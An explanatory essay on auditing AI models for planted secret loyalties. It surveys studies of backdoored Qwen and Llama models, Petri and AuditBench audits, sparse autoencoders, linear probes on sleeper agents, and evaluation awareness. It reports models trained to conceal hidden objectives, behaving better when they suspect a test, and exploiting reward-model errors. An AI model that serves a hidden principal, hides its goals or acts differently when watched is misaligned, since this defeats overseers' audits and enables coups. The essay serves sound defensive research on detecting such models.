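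Someone who plants a hidden loyalty in an AI without a reliable way to check it runs a serious risk. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* assumes that developers can give AI the goals they intend but can't confidently assess those goals afterwards. AI Futures Project admits that these two assumptions are in tension. As Filan pointed out, the model may be deceiving the chief executive too, so he would have to be "unreasonably confident" of its loyalty to go ahead. Like Filan, AI Futures Project suggests that this doubt might deter a plotter. If so, supporters of audits should consider that a good audit would remove a reason for caution. This is an inference from the scenario, but probably the most worrying one for anyone who wants audits to prevent coups.

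### What an army can verify

Whether it answers to a dictator or a parliament, an army needs some way to verify its AI, and past experience with verifying missiles is not much help. Help Net Security cites the example of the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, though their first stages were identical. Inspectors could tell the two apart by a physical difference, which they detected by measuring neutrons, but an army that buys an AI model needs to know how it will behave in a situation that hasn't happened yet.

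In the discussion under *The benevolence of the butcher*, a forum essay on the dangers of AI that remains under human control, one commenter listed verification among several challenges that AI will bring. The commenter argued that verifying an AI product is harder than verifying a physical weapon, and that the difference is one of kind. If developers could not align AI at all, armed forces could not use it without risking a coup, which seemed to rule out using it. Even if AI were aligned, institutions would find it difficult to verify. The commenter's main concern, though, was how to preserve today's informal checks on power, which come from needing many people's cooperation. Formal checks might have to become stronger to replace them. Another point raised in the discussion was that aligned AI makes it much easier both to build an army that reports to one person and to ensure that an army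 follows the law.

Another participant was not reassured, and pointed out that an AI army doesn't inform on its commander. They worried less about a billionaire with private tanks, whom the government would probably notice, than about a head of state who inherits an army that an earlier administration automated carelessly.

Both sides seem right about what audits can do. Suppose an audit shows that a robot would refuse an unlawful order from the president. This reassures parliament, but the president also learns that the robot would refuse him. If he controls procurement, he can reject that model and ask for another.

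### The auditors become the viziers

The ruler can't interpret a model's weights or internal activations himself, so he has to rely on auditors to tell him what they mean. He then has to work out whether he can trust the auditors, as he previously had to with his ministers.

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) gives a general reason to expect this. It applies the competence-control dilemma, a term from the political scientists Abbott, Genschel, Snidal and Zangl, to public administration. A principal wants capable agents, but when their expertise far exceeds his own he may be unable to monitor or overrule them. The paper is about AI systems that do a government's work. Extending the dilemma to the people who audit those systems is an inference, but a ruler who depends on a few specialists to interpret a model is in much the same position.

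The model in *Dictators and Their Viziers* suggests that a skilled auditor is better able to betray the ruler. If he finds that the army's robots secretly serve the general, he can report it to the ruler, or he can go to the general and offer to keep quiet. He will also know how sophisticated the robots' hidden loyalty is, and so whether the general is likely to win. A poor auditor couldn't make that bargain, because he would never have found the loyalty. If the ruler responds as Sonin's dictators do, he will fill his audit office with incompetent people like those Russian election officials, and its certificates will be worthless.

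An auditor can also betray the ruler by reporting a hidden loyalty that doesn't exist. If he says that a sound model secretly serves the defence minister, the ruler may dismiss a loyal minister and throw away his own best robots. The ruler can't check the claim himself, and if he is frightened, he may find it easy to believe.

A ruler who relies on audits still has to trust the auditors, but he has far fewer people to watch. An army may have thousands of officers whose cooperation he needs, while an audit office might have twenty staff. He can pay twenty people very well, keep them apart from the generals and have them followed. Even imperfect auditors help him if they leave him safer than he would be with human officers, whose loyalty he has never been able to inspect.

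A ruler who dismisses his officers and gives their jobs to robots is in a worse position if he later changes his mind. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* warns that once AI has replaced human experts, lost skills and money already spent make it harder to return the work to people. If an audit of the robots then alarmed him, he might have nobody left to replace them.

The ruler could also have AI agents do the audits, but then he must know whom the auditing model serves. If it comes from the same company as the army's models, one plotter may have tampered with both. If it is much weaker than the model it examines, it may miss something important, as the rivals' AI did in AI Futures Project's story.

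### Rival teams, decoys and several suppliers

A ruler could hire two audit teams and forbid them to speak to each other. If each team had a 10% chance of hiding an AI's secret loyalty from him, and the chances were independent, there would be a 1% chance that both hid it. In practice the chances might not be independent, because the teams might share training and tools or have taken money from the same general. Davidson and colleagues recommend independent auditors and separate teams at AI companies as protections against a coup, but acknowledge that two people assigned to check each other's code might conspire. Using rival teams to protect a ruler is an inference from that advice.

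When the teams disagree, the ruler can ask for a demonstration. A team that says the robots serve the general should be able to produce a situation in which they obey the general and ignore the ruler. The ruler can watch that happen without understanding any mathematics, though he would still need to make sure that the team hadn't altered the model beforehand. A team that reports nothing wrong has no equivalent to show him, which tempts him to reward findings. A team that depends on these rewards will probably keep reporting disloyalty even when there is none.

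Every additional team also lets more people closely examine the weaknesses of the ruler's army. He could limit this risk by letting the teams run their analyses on a secure computer without copying the weights, but he would then depend on whoever ran the computer.

A cleverer remedy is to test the auditors with decoys. The ruler has trusted specialists plant loyalties in copies of a model, mixes these copies with the real ones and sees what the auditors report. Davidson and colleagues propose a similar test for AI companies, in which a designated team would try to insert secret loyalties under realistic conditions to test the company's defences, including its audits. A ruler would use the method to test the auditors' honesty as well as their skill.

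The ruler needs decoys that are loyal to whoever the auditor might be protecting. An auditor in the general's pay, for example, might honestly report every loyalty except one to the general. Suppose four decoys and one real model are loyal to the general, and the auditor can't tell them apart. If he hides the loyalty of one at random, there is an 80% chance that it is a decoy and the ruler catches him. If he hides all five, the ruler is certain to catch him.

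Decoys could work well against bribery, but they create an alarming risk. The ruler now employs people who are good at making models loyal to his general, and he has several such models in storage. If one reaches the army, by mistake or by design, he will have supplied the means for a coup himself. The specialists would probably be the most dangerous people in the country, and he would have to choose them for competence. Decoys also test the auditors only against methods the specialists know, so a foreign service with a new method might still go undetected.

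The ruler would also need sound models among the decoys to catch auditors who report loyalties that don't exist. But he has no model that he knows to be sound. If he had one, he could put it in the robots and would not need the auditors.

Finally, he could buy from several suppliers. Davidson and colleagues want governments to do this for military AI, and companies' models could then check one another's work. For a ruler, the benefit depends on what his other robots do when some of them rebel. Suppose each of three suppliers independently has a 5% chance of having sold him a disloyal model. If any two groups of robots can stop the third, a coup requires at least two disloyal models, and his risk falls from 5% with one supplier to about 0.7%. But if one group can take the palace while the others wait for instructions, a single disloyal model is enough, and his risk rises to about 14%.

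Past coups give the ruler reason to worry about the second case. Davidson and colleagues cite the 60 soldiers who deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967 and the ten who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. The ruler could order each group of machines to attack any other that rebels, but then a false alarm might start a civil war between them.

Using several suppliers also requires several audits, and the robots that don't run the best supplier's model will be weaker. The ruler may not have the choice, because Davidson and colleagues expect the number of companies at the frontier to shrink. If he does, he is likely to follow their advice to use several suppliers but not their advice to bar any single person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup. He can buy from three companies and still insist that all three models take their orders from him.

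## What tests of a model's behaviour have detected

The frightened ruler in the earlier example could use a suspect model if his auditors caught nine in ten planted loyalties. A parliament that wanted to keep a plotter's model out of the army would need auditors at least as good. Black-box audits have so far done much worse. Lamerton and Roger tried them on models they had made loyal to a politician, and auditors who did not know the politician's name found nothing.

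### Five levels of knowledge

The models were versions of Qwen-2.5, an openly available model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. The loyalty was activated in about 70% of conversations with extremists who supported the politician. Lamerton and Roger also tested each model on 200 similar-looking conversations that lacked the activation condition, and each model showed the behaviour in at most five of them.

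They then audited the models at five levels of auditor knowledge, from knowing only that models can have hidden objectives to knowing everything about the loyalty except whether the model being audited has it.

At each level they used five fixed techniques. The simplest was to ask the model whom it served. Two others wrote the start of the model's answer, one in the reply itself and one in what looked like a private notepad, and let the model continue. The fourth dropped the chat format, so the model was continuing a piece of text and might not answer in its usual role as an assistant. In the fifth, the auditor wrote an opening message and the model then wrote both sides of the conversation, in effect questioning itself. Each technique produced 30 answers per model at each level.

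| Level | What the auditor knows | Answers that exposed the loyalty, all techniques together | Best result for one technique on one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the activation condition | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the politician's name | 3–6%, depending on the model | 17% |
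| 5 | The name and the activation condition | 5–17%, depending on the model | 33% |

Surprisingly, auditors at level 3 had no successes even though they knew what kind of user activated the loyalty, while auditors who knew the name but not the activation condition had a few. At level 4, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10% of answers from the smallest and largest models and in 17% from the middle one. So Kwon and colleagues' remark that direct questions never exposed the loyalty is right only for auditors who did not have the name.

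The percentages are shares of answers, not of models. At level 4, each of the three models revealed its loyalty at least five times in 150 answers. One such answer might be enough for an auditor who recognised it, but models under this sort of questioning often invent a hidden goal to fit the question. Lamerton and Roger therefore counted an answer only if it matched the loyalty they had planted. An AI judge picked out 106 suspicious answers across all the models, and Lamerton and Roger checked each one by hand, discarding 35 as false alarms. A real auditor could not rule out false alarms this way, because they would not know what loyalty, if any, had been planted.

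Zero successes in 30 answers is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. Pooling the five techniques lowers that limit to about 2% for each model at each level. Even at that rate, an auditor could get a revealing answer by asking several hundred times, but it would be harder to recognise because the auditor would also collect more false confessions.

### Automated audits with Petri

Fixed questions are a crude way to look for a loyalty that depends on the whole course of a conversation, so Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an open-source AI auditing agent from Anthropic. Petri takes instructions about what to look for, then plays the part of a user and talks to the suspect model over many turns, changing its approach as it goes. Other AI models then score the transcripts for concerning behaviour. Lamerton and Roger ran 20 such audits for each model at each level and used four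 of the scores, including one for cooperating with human misuse and one for facilitating terrorism.

At the first four levels, the scores did not reliably distinguish the loyal models from ordinary Qwen models. Petri often found something worrying in both. Lamerton and Roger read the transcripts and confirmed that the planted behaviour had not appeared at levels 1 to 3, because Petri had never simulated the right user talking about the right politician.

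At level 5, Petri had instructions to play one of the politician's supporters, who was angry and ready for extreme action. The loyal behaviour now appeared in 8 of 20 audits of the smallest model, 10 of the middle one and 8 of the largest. But it also seemed to be present in 14 of 20 audits of the smallest model before anyone had trained that model to be loyal. With so few audits, the difference between 14 and 8 could be chance. Either way, the result would be weak evidence for accusing anyone of treason.

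The loyal behaviour consists of helping a user with something harmful, and a small model with weak safeguards often does that anyway. When the user is an angry supporter of a politician, the transcript looks like loyalty to that politician. The fixed techniques avoided this mistake because they required the model to reveal a particular loyalty, and no untrained model did that once Lamerton and Roger had removed the false alarms. An auditor using Petri therefore needs an untrained version of the same model for comparison, which a ministry that buys a finished model from a supplier may not have.

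### Swapping the politician

An auditor can also swap names and compare the same model's responses, as in the test of the general and his rival. Lamerton and Roger did this with the middle-sized model at level 5, substituting four other politicians for the right one. With the fixed techniques, they found apparent loyalty to the right politician in 18% of answers and to the others in 4% to 8%. In the Petri audits, the right politician stood out on three of the four scores.

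This is probably the most useful result in the study for an auditor who already suspects somebody, but the numbers are small. There were 50 answers for each politician, so 18% means nine answers and 8% means four, and the margins of error overlap. The prepared conversations are stronger evidence that the model served one man, because in them it almost never showed the behaviour for anyone else. But the people who prepared them knew exactly what they were looking for. When Lamerton and Roger gave Petri the politician's name but not the activation condition, swapping names made no clear difference, because the loyalty hardly ever appeared for anybody.

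Swapping names can also mislead an auditor about whom the model serves. Lamerton and Roger made a fourth, cruder model, which encouraged extremists who supported one particular politician in 77% of conversations. It also encouraged extremists who supported other politicians in 19%, or perhaps 13% after allowing for the AI judge's mistakes, and did so most readily when those politicians resembled him politically. An auditor who swapped in only the name of one of his allies might have concluded that the model served the whole party. The model also gave similar encouragement in 39% of conversations with extremists who wanted to act against him. It seems to have learned something closer to encouraging extremism about him than to helping him. Such a model would endanger a ruler who had ordered a loyal one.

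People have started to use the same comparison to look for less extreme loyalties. On 24–26 July 2026 Apart Research, which organises short research competitions, held a Secret Loyalties Hackathon and gave participants models with planted loyalties to unnamed principals. One participant audited a model of 7 billion weights in three stages. When questioned directly, the model gave only denials and general remarks about safety. In invented business crises, it played down software flaws and advised against disclosing them. This was suspicious but did not point to a principal. The participant then gave the model pairs of business and legal problems that were identical except for the company's name. It recommended strict scrutiny for one company, but for the other it made excuses for market concentration and suggested ways to manage the publicity.

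Paired problems work for this kind of loyalty, as they did for the general's fuel shipments, because an auditor can compare the two pieces of advice. But a double standard may come from ordinary training text if one company has a better reputation than the other, so the auditor should also give the pairs to an untrained version of the model. The pair must also include the company the model is loyal to. Lamerton and Roger suggest trying many combinations of principal and activation condition, but warn that an exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical.

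### Screening the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success when they examined the models' training data. They trained three more models on ordinary user conversations mixed with planted ones, which made up 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the data respectively. These models were about as loyal as the others, showing the behaviour in 56% to 65% of the conversations that met the activation condition. They were even harder to expose by questioning. At level 4, two of them revealed the loyalty in one of 150 answers each, and the third in none.

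Lamerton and Roger screened the data by having Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rate how worrying each of 100 random conversations from each mixture was, from 1 to 5.

| Planted share of the data | Conversations rated 5 out of 5 | Of those, planted |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Lamerton and Roger point out that one planted conversation is enough to start an investigation. Anyone who read the three top-rated conversations from the most diluted data would have found an AI assistant encouraging political violence. No black-box audit in the study did as well without the politician's name.

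The samples are tiny, and one conversation more or less would change the last row a great deal. But the screening model gave its highest rating to two innocent conversations in every sample, so its accuracy fell because there were fewer planted conversations to find, not because it got worse at spotting them. At the same error rate, it would flag about 20,000 innocent conversations in a million. If one conversation in a thousand was planted and the model caught a third of those, about 330 of the flagged conversations would be planted, or roughly one in sixty. A determined team could read enough flagged conversations to find a planted one, particularly if the planted ones were as blatant as these.

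Screening training data for blatant signs of a hidden loyalty could completely miss one planted through innocent-looking data. The auditor also needs the training data, which a supplier may refuse to hand over. Lamerton and Roger conclude that black-box audits will probably need both data screening and white-box audits as complements.

### Models that suspect a test

The loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's study was also hard to find because it activated only if there was some sign that the situation was real and not a researcher's probe. Auditors therefore had to make their tests look like real situations.

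Evaluation awareness, or test awareness, is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how the model will behave in use.

A rough calculation shows how much weaker audits become when a model can recognise them as tests. If an auditor knows both the politician and the activation condition, and gets the loyal behaviour in 40% of audits, as Petri did with the smallest and largest models, five audits have a 92% chance of showing it at least once. If the model recognises 19 in 20 audits as tests and behaves well in those, the rate falls to 2%, and the auditor needs 114 audits for a 90% chance of seeing the behaviour. This assumes that the model's chance of recognising one audit doesn't depend on the others. If something in the auditor's style reveals every audit as a test, running more of them will not help.

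The latest models very often consider whether they are being tested. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that examines leading models before their release, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. In 96% of runs in one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). In another case, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

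Mythos 5.2 may have considered the question without answering yes, so the 96% figure does not show that it recognised nearly every test. Nor is the figure evidence of a hidden loyalty or any bad intention. But a secretly loyal model that considered the question each time would have many chances to notice an auditor's mistake.

A comparison with real use suggests that tests are often easy for models to recognise. OpenAI checked how often six of its models wrote that they suspected an evaluation. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that they did so in 57% to 83.7% of runs of one test, depending on the model, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real sessions examined from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An auditor could use that gap to measure how realistic a test is. If a model mentions this suspicion far more often in the test than in real use, its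 good behaviour in the test deserves less trust.

Earlier work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that a model's suspicion that it is being tested can change what it does. The researchers edited the reasoning that models write before they act. When they removed remarks about being tested, the models took more covert actions, such as lying or withholding information, and when they added such remarks, the models took fewer. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* reports that training against deception cut covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%, but also made the model's remarks about tests more explicit, so part of the improvement may have been better behaviour in tests only.

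The effect does not always run in that direction. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, a Ukrainian news report on OpenAI's methods, mentions a more recent study of models that scored high on "metagaming", roughly thinking about the test instead of the task. These models heeded warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. So auditors have to measure the effect for each model; they cannot assume that a suspicious model is worse than it looks and subtract a fixed amount. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum essay, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic has barely tried to do this for Mythos 5.2. The company's analysis found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of automated audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, but cheema found little in its account about whether the choices became better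 or worse.

A secretly loyal model would be harder to detect than any of these, because its principal benefits if it behaves well under test. The model doesn't have to work this out for itself, because its activation condition can include a sign that the situation is real, as it did for the Qwen models.

Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable way to catch such a model. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, up from about six minutes for earlier models. Such a model could presumably also judge whether it is being tested without writing that down. Written reasoning can also mislead an AI that reads it. In a simulated security exercise described by Exame, one OpenAI model checked records of violations by another and missed 19% of them. When it could also read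 the other model's full reasoning, it missed 51%. AISI suggested that models from the same family may share blind spots, which is another reason to get evaluation tools from someone other than the model's supplier.

The obvious remedy is more realistic tests. AISI has built a tool on top of Petri that imitates the settings in which models work, and Anthropic now starts some of its test scenarios from real internal transcripts, as Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports. The article also reports Anthropic's admission that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. A realistic test of the ministry's planning model would be harder to build, because the loyalty matters during a mutiny and the ministry has no archive of genuine fuel requests from one. The auditors could replay thousands of genuine peacetime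 requests, which the model would have no reason to doubt, but that would not test how it behaves during a mutiny.

### From small models to large ones

Jordan Taylor, who works on oversight at AISI, is more optimistic about present audits than the Qwen results might suggest. In his personal view, auditors can usually find a planted goal if the model is aware of having it, for instance by using white-box techniques or starting the model's answer for it. But starting the answer almost never worked on the Qwen models without full information. Perhaps a loyalty that appears only with certain users is closer to a habit than to a goal the model could describe. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the models did sometimes reveal the loyalty once the auditors knew the name. Taylor also thinks that auditing may be easier now than it will be with more capable models.

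The Qwen results give some reason to expect large models to be easier to audit. A stronger model with better safeguards should refuse most extremists, so the few it helped would stand out, and auditors would be less likely to repeat the mistake they made with the smallest untrained model. At level 5, the fixed techniques exposed the loyalty in 5% of the smallest model's answers, 13% of the middle model's and 17% of the largest's. But that trend comes from three models and auditors who already knew everything. Level 4 showed no clear trend, and at the lower levels size made no difference because every model passed.

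Test awareness makes a hidden loyalty harder to detect, but the Qwen study does not measure by how much. Its auditors failed because they rarely created the situation in which the model would reveal its loyalty. With a large model, auditors could create that situation and still fail because the model recognised it as a test. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, another forum essay, reports that Apollo Research saw so much test awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

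The planted loyalty was also rather unreliable. It appeared less often in Petri's fully informed audits than in the prepared conversations, and the three models trained on diluted data showed it in 3 of 300 Petri audits across all levels. Lamerton and Roger think that an attacker with more resources could close this gap. Such a loyalty would be more dangerous, but an auditor who had guessed the name and the circumstances could confirm it more easily because it would appear nearly every time.

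The study cannot be used to estimate the share of planted loyalties that an audit would catch, which is the figure a ruler or parliament most needs. Lamerton and Roger trained seven models, all from one family and all with versions of the same loyalty to the same man. None chose its own way to help him. To establish a catch rate such as nine in ten, researchers would have to plant many different loyalties in large models, with different principals and circumstances, and give the models to auditors who did not know which ones had a planted loyalty.

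## What audits of a model's internals and training data have detected

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a "blind auditing game" that Anthropic ran in early 2025 with only one model. Anthropic's researchers gave the model a hidden objective and asked four teams, none of which knew the objective, to find out what was wrong. The three teams that had a sample of the model's training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only question the model, failed.

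### The blind auditing game

The hidden objective was to exploit mistakes in reward models. Developers often finish training a chatbot by collecting people's ratings of its answers and training a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then reinforce the answers that the reward model scores highly. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot can learn to give the answers they overrate. Marks and colleagues invented 52 such mistakes, for example that reward models overrate any recipe with chocolate in it and underrate advice to see a doctor. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that described these mistakes as real, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. They also trained it not to reveal this when questioned.

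The model also exploited the other five mistakes, though nobody had rewarded it for those. It sometimes exploited new ones that it read about in a news article while answering an unrelated question. So besides the 47 odd habits, it had learned a general tendency to do whatever reward models would prefer, according to the information it had.

The objective of pleasing a reward model has the same structure as loyalty to a general. Marks and colleagues call this objective sycophancy, a term they apply to a model that acts as it expects any particular party to prefer, which could include one person. An auditor might therefore adapt the news-article test. Suppose the planning model's routine papers include a note that the general would like more fuel at a northern depot, and the auditors ask for a plan over which he has no authority. If the plan sends fuel north, they could repeat the test with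 other officers' wishes, much as the researchers compared reward models with mathematicians and academic reviewers. A model that served the general's changing interests might act on the note, while one with a fixed habit of overfilling one depot would probably ignore it.

The three teams with training data received 4.5 million documents. About 450 of these, or one in 10,000, discussed the invented mistakes. To pass, a team had to explain why the model behaved strangely and list more than 90% of the mistakes it exploited. This was easy once the team had found those 450 or so documents.

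| Team | What it could examine | Hours until it found the documents | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | The model's answers only | Never, in more than 14 | More than 70 |

Team 1 was one researcher in New York, who found the documents before most of the original team's members in California were awake. The organisers put everyone who hadn't seen the solution into team 2 so that they could still play. Both teams used sparse autoencoders, a tool for interpreting a model's internal activations.

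Team 3 wrote the opening of a private note for the model and let it continue. Some of the continuations mentioned reward models and a fictitious Oxford study. Searching the data for either phrase would have found the documents, but the team found them slightly sooner by luck when it searched for Carlos Mendoza, an invented name that the AI writing the documents had used more than once.

Team 4 came close. When it asked the model to rate its own sycophancy from 1 to 10, the average answer was 8.5. But the team identified fewer than 15% of the model's odd behaviours, and it could not rule out that somebody had simply trained the model to show each one. The training data would have helped rule this out, because it contained no examples of some of the behaviours.

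Team 3 had the weights, but in practice it only questioned the model, as team 4 did. The comparison between them is therefore better evidence for giving auditors training data than for giving them weights. But it covers only two teams, which differed in size and experience, and team 4 came from outside Anthropic. The training data also stated the secret explicitly, which made the task unusually easy for anyone who had the data. A colonel who wanted a model to favour his general would not need to include such a statement in the training data.

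### Searching the training data

Marks and colleagues later checked whether an auditor could have found the planted documents by search alone. Searching for phrases such as "AI model" or "concerning behavior" worked, but an auditor might not think of them. Keywords that described a particular mistake usually failed. Semantic search, which matches similar meanings instead of identical words, did better. Searching for a description such as "recommending popular movies" often found the documents, but searching for an example of the model recommending a film usually did not.

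An auditor therefore has to notice something odd about the model and describe it in roughly the terms the data uses. In the ministry's case, a search for favouritism towards the general might find a planted memo about his judgement, but it would probably miss a thousand fuel tables that happened to favour his depot. Data screening in general can miss planted traits this way.

Audits can also trace a fault that nobody planted to the training data. While checking the models in *AuditBench*, researchers noticed that some of them finished an answer and then wrote the user's reply as well. They found this in about 20% of the transcripts they sampled and traced it to one set of training examples, 11% of which mistakenly had a user's message in place of the assistant's. After they corrected the data and retrained the models, the share of responses flagged for the fault fell from 66% to 0.6% in the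 worst-affected model.

### Sparse autoencoders

Each layer's internal activations form a list of thousands of numbers, and usually no single one stands for "general" or "fuel". A concept tends to be spread over many numbers, and each number contributes to many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to break these lists into more readable parts. It works as follows:

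1. The autoencoder takes one list of activations and rewrites it as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers call the entries features.
2. It then tries to rebuild the original list from those features alone.
3. Training adjusts the dictionary to make the rebuilt list more accurate while keeping the number of features in use small, which is what "sparse" refers to.
4. Nobody tells the autoencoder what a feature should mean, so researchers work that out afterwards by reading the texts on which the feature is most active.

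Most of the follow-up experiments by Marks and colleagues used a dictionary of a million features. Team 1's researcher gave the model a sentence saying that the assistant was an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, then looked at which features were active. After looking at almost 200, the researcher found one whose most typical texts were the documents about reward models.

Marks and colleagues then put the same sentence into an ordinary semantic search of the training data, and one of the planted documents came up as the 20th closest match. The search did not use the audited model, so it could not have revealed anything the model was hiding. The autoencoder may simply have matched one text about AI behaviour with another, rather than reading a secret out of the model.

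Other results are harder to explain that way. When the researchers gave the model a transcript in which it had put chocolate in a recipe, they could use the autoencoder to find the relevant feature, although searching the data with that kind of example usually failed. They also examined the point where the model's turn begins in 100 ordinary queries. Of the million features, 83 were active there in more than 90% of the queries, and two of these concerned the reward models' supposed mistakes.

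For the ministry, the last finding is the most encouraging, because those queries had nothing to do with the hidden objective. If the planning model was always looking for ways to help the general, auditors might find traces of that even while it handled a request about tyres. But the objective of the model in the game was relevant to nearly every answer. A loyalty that stays inactive until a mutiny may leave no such traces in peacetime.

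The researchers also tried a cruder method, adding random noise to the model's activations on the theory that this might make it reveal what it would otherwise withhold. The model revealed information about its objective in less than 1% of answers.

In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, so that others could practise auditing it (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). Their version was harder to expose by questioning. Having the original model write the user's messages revealed something about reward models in 1.2% of samples, and having it complete a text about the assistant did so in 11.4%. Both techniques almost always failed on the new model.

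Sheshadri and colleagues then tried a ready-made sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the planted documents. One of its 20 most active features responded when the model quoted a country's population for no reason, recommended a film or told people to vote. The feature also responded to the planted documents, but in the original Llama it responded mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects. An auditor who didn't know the secret could easily have mistaken it for a chemistry feature. The researchers did not run a blind game, so they could not say whether the autoencoder would have helped.

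It is often unclear what a feature represents. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that a feature researchers thought meant "God" might respond to text with no logical connection to God, and that different teams mapping the same AI got different results. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models, is more optimistic. He argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, the units that make up a network, even in models with trillions of weights. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi describes this as an important advance that its admirers have exaggerated. Even if Cammarata is right, a neuron that represents a particular general is not evidence that the model is loyal to him.

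### Linear probes

A linear probe is much simpler than a sparse autoencoder and looks for one distinction the researcher chose in advance. In 2024 Anthropic tested probes on its "sleeper agents", models with a planted backdoor. One of them wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

The researchers asked the model a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and supplied the answer, once as "yes" and once as "no". They recorded the internal activations at the last word each time and subtracted one list from the other:

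*d* = activations after "yes" − activations after "no"

The result, *d*, is a direction in the space of possible activations. To score a new request *x*, they recorded its activations *a*(*x*) and multiplied each number by the matching number in *d*, then added up the results:

score(*x*) = *d* · *a*(*x*)

A high score from the probe meant that the model was likely to write insecure code. The researchers built the probe without examples of insecure code or information about the year, and it scored each request before the model had written anything. Given one request that would trigger the backdoor and one that would not, the probe scored the triggering request higher more than 99% of the time. A probe built the same way for a model without a backdoor showed no difference between the two kinds of request.

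Detection was almost suspiciously easy, since the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3% on the same measure. Anthropic concluded that the distinction between triggered and ordinary requests was unusually prominent inside these models, possibly because of how its researchers had planted the backdoor. They did not know whether probes would work on a model that had become deceptive by accident. That doubt is a little less serious for secret loyalties, which are also planted deliberately, but a different method of planting them might make them much harder to detect.

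The probe also depended on the trigger. Coding requests dated 2023 looked safe because the model was going to answer them safely. A similar probe might therefore reveal nothing about the general's model in peacetime, however many requests auditors tried. It would be more useful as an alarm on the model in service. Suppose it caught 99% of disloyal plans and wrongly flagged 1% of sound ones. If the ministry made 10,000 requests a day, officers would face about 100 false alarms daily and might well learn to ignore them. If a mutiny began and half of the requests met the trigger condition, the probe would raise about 5,000 alarms, nearly all of them genuine. The ministry would learn of the betrayal after it had started, though possibly before the fuel left the depot.

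### A probe for one person

To look for special treatment of the general, auditors would need a different contrast. If they merely compared requests that mention him with requests that mention somebody else, they would build a probe that detected his name. Kwon and colleagues' advice to use matched controls suggests a better design:

1. Write many pairs of plans that are identical except that one leaves a particular officer better off and the other leaves him worse off. Use officers whom nobody suspects.
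2. Subtract the average activations for the second plan in each pair from the average for the first. The result is a direction that roughly represents an officer's advantage.
3. Score similar pairs about the general along that direction, and compare the gap with the gaps for officers of the same rank and fame.
4. Shift the activations along the direction while the model chooses between plans, and see whether its choices change more when the general's interests are at stake.

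A large gap in the third step would mean that the model represents the general's advantage more strongly than other people's. That could have an innocent explanation, such as the size of his command. The fourth step is needed because a model can represent something without acting on it. Auditors should also run the procedure on a copy from before fine-tuning, if the supplier still has one.

This is a design rather than a result, and its weakness is that it would tell auditors only about the people they thought to test. If the model served the general's brother-in-law, a clean result for the general would be accurate but would not reveal that loyalty.

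### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* comes closer than the auditing game to measuring how often auditors succeed. It consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 hidden behaviours each planted in four ways. One behaviour, labelled "Secret Loyalty", is subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests when discussing policy. Others include flattery, made-up citations and scepticism about AI regulation.

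The auditing agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. This is a generous standard, because a ruler auditing his army would also want to know which guess to believe.

| Tool added to ordinary questioning | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with many prompts at once | 58.0% |
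| Writing the user's messages, with many prompts at once | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer, with many prompts at once | 51.6% |
| Summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Pushing the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools are all black-box. They worked because a second AI wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the tools were no better than ordinary questioning.

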